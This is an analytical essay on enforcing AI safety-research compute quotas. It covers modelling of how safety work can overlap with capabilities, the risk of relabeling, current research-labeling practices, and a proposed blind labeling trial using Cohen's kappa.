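Even if every company labeled its work honestly, a quota would slow capabilities research by less than the percentages suggest. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why with a model of one AI company. The company starts with 50% of its computing power on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers, and would develop AI better than top human experts in 18 months. A regulator moves computing power into safety to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any advance may be delayed.

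In some versions, safety work also advances capabilities, with each unit of computation spent on safety counting as 0.2 units of capabilities research. If x is the share spent on capabilities and s the share spent on safety, research moves at

√[(x + 0.2s) ÷ (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)]

times its original pace. Raising s from 5% to 14.5% and leaving x at 50% makes research about 2% faster, though the company has moved nothing into it.

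The effect is larger when the capabilities share is small. The AI Futures Project similarly assumes that safety work filling a 25% quota would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power spent on them directly. With a 5% capabilities quota, the real share would then be 10%. If research speeds up with the square root of computation, as Gan assumes, it would go about 41% faster than the quota seems to allow. If safety work advanced capabilities half as much as direct spending, instead of a fifth as much, research would go about 87% faster. These ratios are assumptions, and measuring the true one would require someone to sort the work by its effect.

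Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the ten of thirteen versions where safety work does not advance capabilities, the fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best constant shares tested. When safety work does advance capabilities, the gap reaches 5.9 points at the smallest budget in this test. The gap would disappear if the regulator knew in advance whether safety work advances capabilities, but knowing that safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

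Most of that gap is a missed chance to improve safety. In the version that adds only the overlap, the extra speed does little harm under the fixed rule, raising the chance of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%. But faster progress also brings customers better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about the overlap would have room to shift more computing power into safety, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 53%.

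That reasoning applies only if the regulator wants the frontier to keep advancing. Under a research treaty, the extra speed would be a violation, and better models would not make up for it. The catastrophe figures also come from the AI Futures Project's own worked example, so they follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that the regulator sees every share correctly, so relabeling would add to the problem that the overlap already creates.

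### How people sort AI research today

AI companies do not yet keep the records that such a rule needs. According to Gan, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock listing that it plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The 6% estimate for safety comes from one week of best-effort labels. Conditions were about as favorable as they could be, because the people applying the labels worked for the company and had no quota to meet.

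In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models lead under human supervision. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Inspectors would instead have to sort work by its purpose, which is harder to see in a record of an agent's session than who led the work. A government could hardly accept ratings from a model owned by the company under inspection.

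In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), working outside the companies, sorted 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to help identify papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts. They found 1,178, about one in eight, and divided these into eight narrower categories.

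In their survey, Strauss and colleagues count alignment as safety research, and under alignment they include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict advances in the algorithms for that stage of training. A paper on a better way to train a model with human feedback could therefore be safety research in the survey and restricted research under the treaty. Strauss and colleagues also count work on how people use AI products as safety research, which an earlier survey of company research left out.

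Sorting errors matter less for a quota than for a ban. Suppose inspectors draw 200 jobs at random from a company's safety quota, and reviewers judge one job in ten wrongly, in either direction. If all the jobs are safety work, the reviewers will call about 20 of them capabilities research. If a fifth of the jobs are really capabilities research, they will call about 52 of them that. Chance would rarely move the first count by more than eight, so inspectors could conclude that the company had counted capabilities research toward its quota without being sure about any single job. Inspectors enforcing a ban on particular research can't rely on totals like these, because they have to find the few projects that broke it.

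The calculation works only if inspectors know how often reviewers misjudge honest safety work, and that rate probably differs between companies. A team that draws out models' dangerous abilities would look more like a capabilities team than a team that studies how models work inside would. If reviewers misjudged 26% of the first team's honest work, the count would be the same 52 jobs.

### A blind labeling trial

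No known published study measures how often independent reviewers agree about whether work inside an AI laboratory is permitted. A trial could measure this without staging any secret projects. Several companies would let the organizers draw finished projects at random from their records, about 250 under each of the three labels, which is enough to measure an agreement rate near 80% to within five percentage points for each label. The projects should be about two years old, so that fewer of them would still contain valuable secrets and everyone could see what had become of the results.

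The organizers would remove the labels and team names, and give each project to several reviewers working separately. The reviewers should include safety researchers, product engineers, people nominated by rival governments, and AI models from different companies. Each would classify the project under a written definition of restricted research, and could answer that it fit both the permitted and restricted categories. They would classify it first from the log entry, again after seeing the code and data, and a third time after seeing a record of how the company used the result.

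Raw agreement would be misleading, because reviewers who call most projects permitted will often agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two reviewers each call a quarter of the projects restricted, they will agree by chance 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of about 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on 95% of the projects would give a kappa of about 0.87.

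Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so the organizers would need something to check their answers against. They could ask each team in confidence what it had been trying to do, and check whether its method went into a later model. The projects where those two tests conflict are the honest overlap, and counting them would give the first real estimate of how common it is. The organizers should also have some teams rewrite their project descriptions to look as harmless as possible, to see how much the reviewers relied on the descriptions.

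Comparing the three rounds would show when inspectors could act. If reviewers agreed only after they had seen how the company used a result, a treaty could punish relabeling but rarely prevent it. The MIRI draft has its Research Controls division answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, and the division could use the projects reviewers disagreed about to decide which boundaries to write down first.

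The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to pilot a safety quota of 5% to 20% now, partly to work out the publication rules. Outside researchers could repeat the labeling on what companies published under the quota. They would still need access to the companies' records to do the same for product work and fine-tuning, which the quota would not cover.
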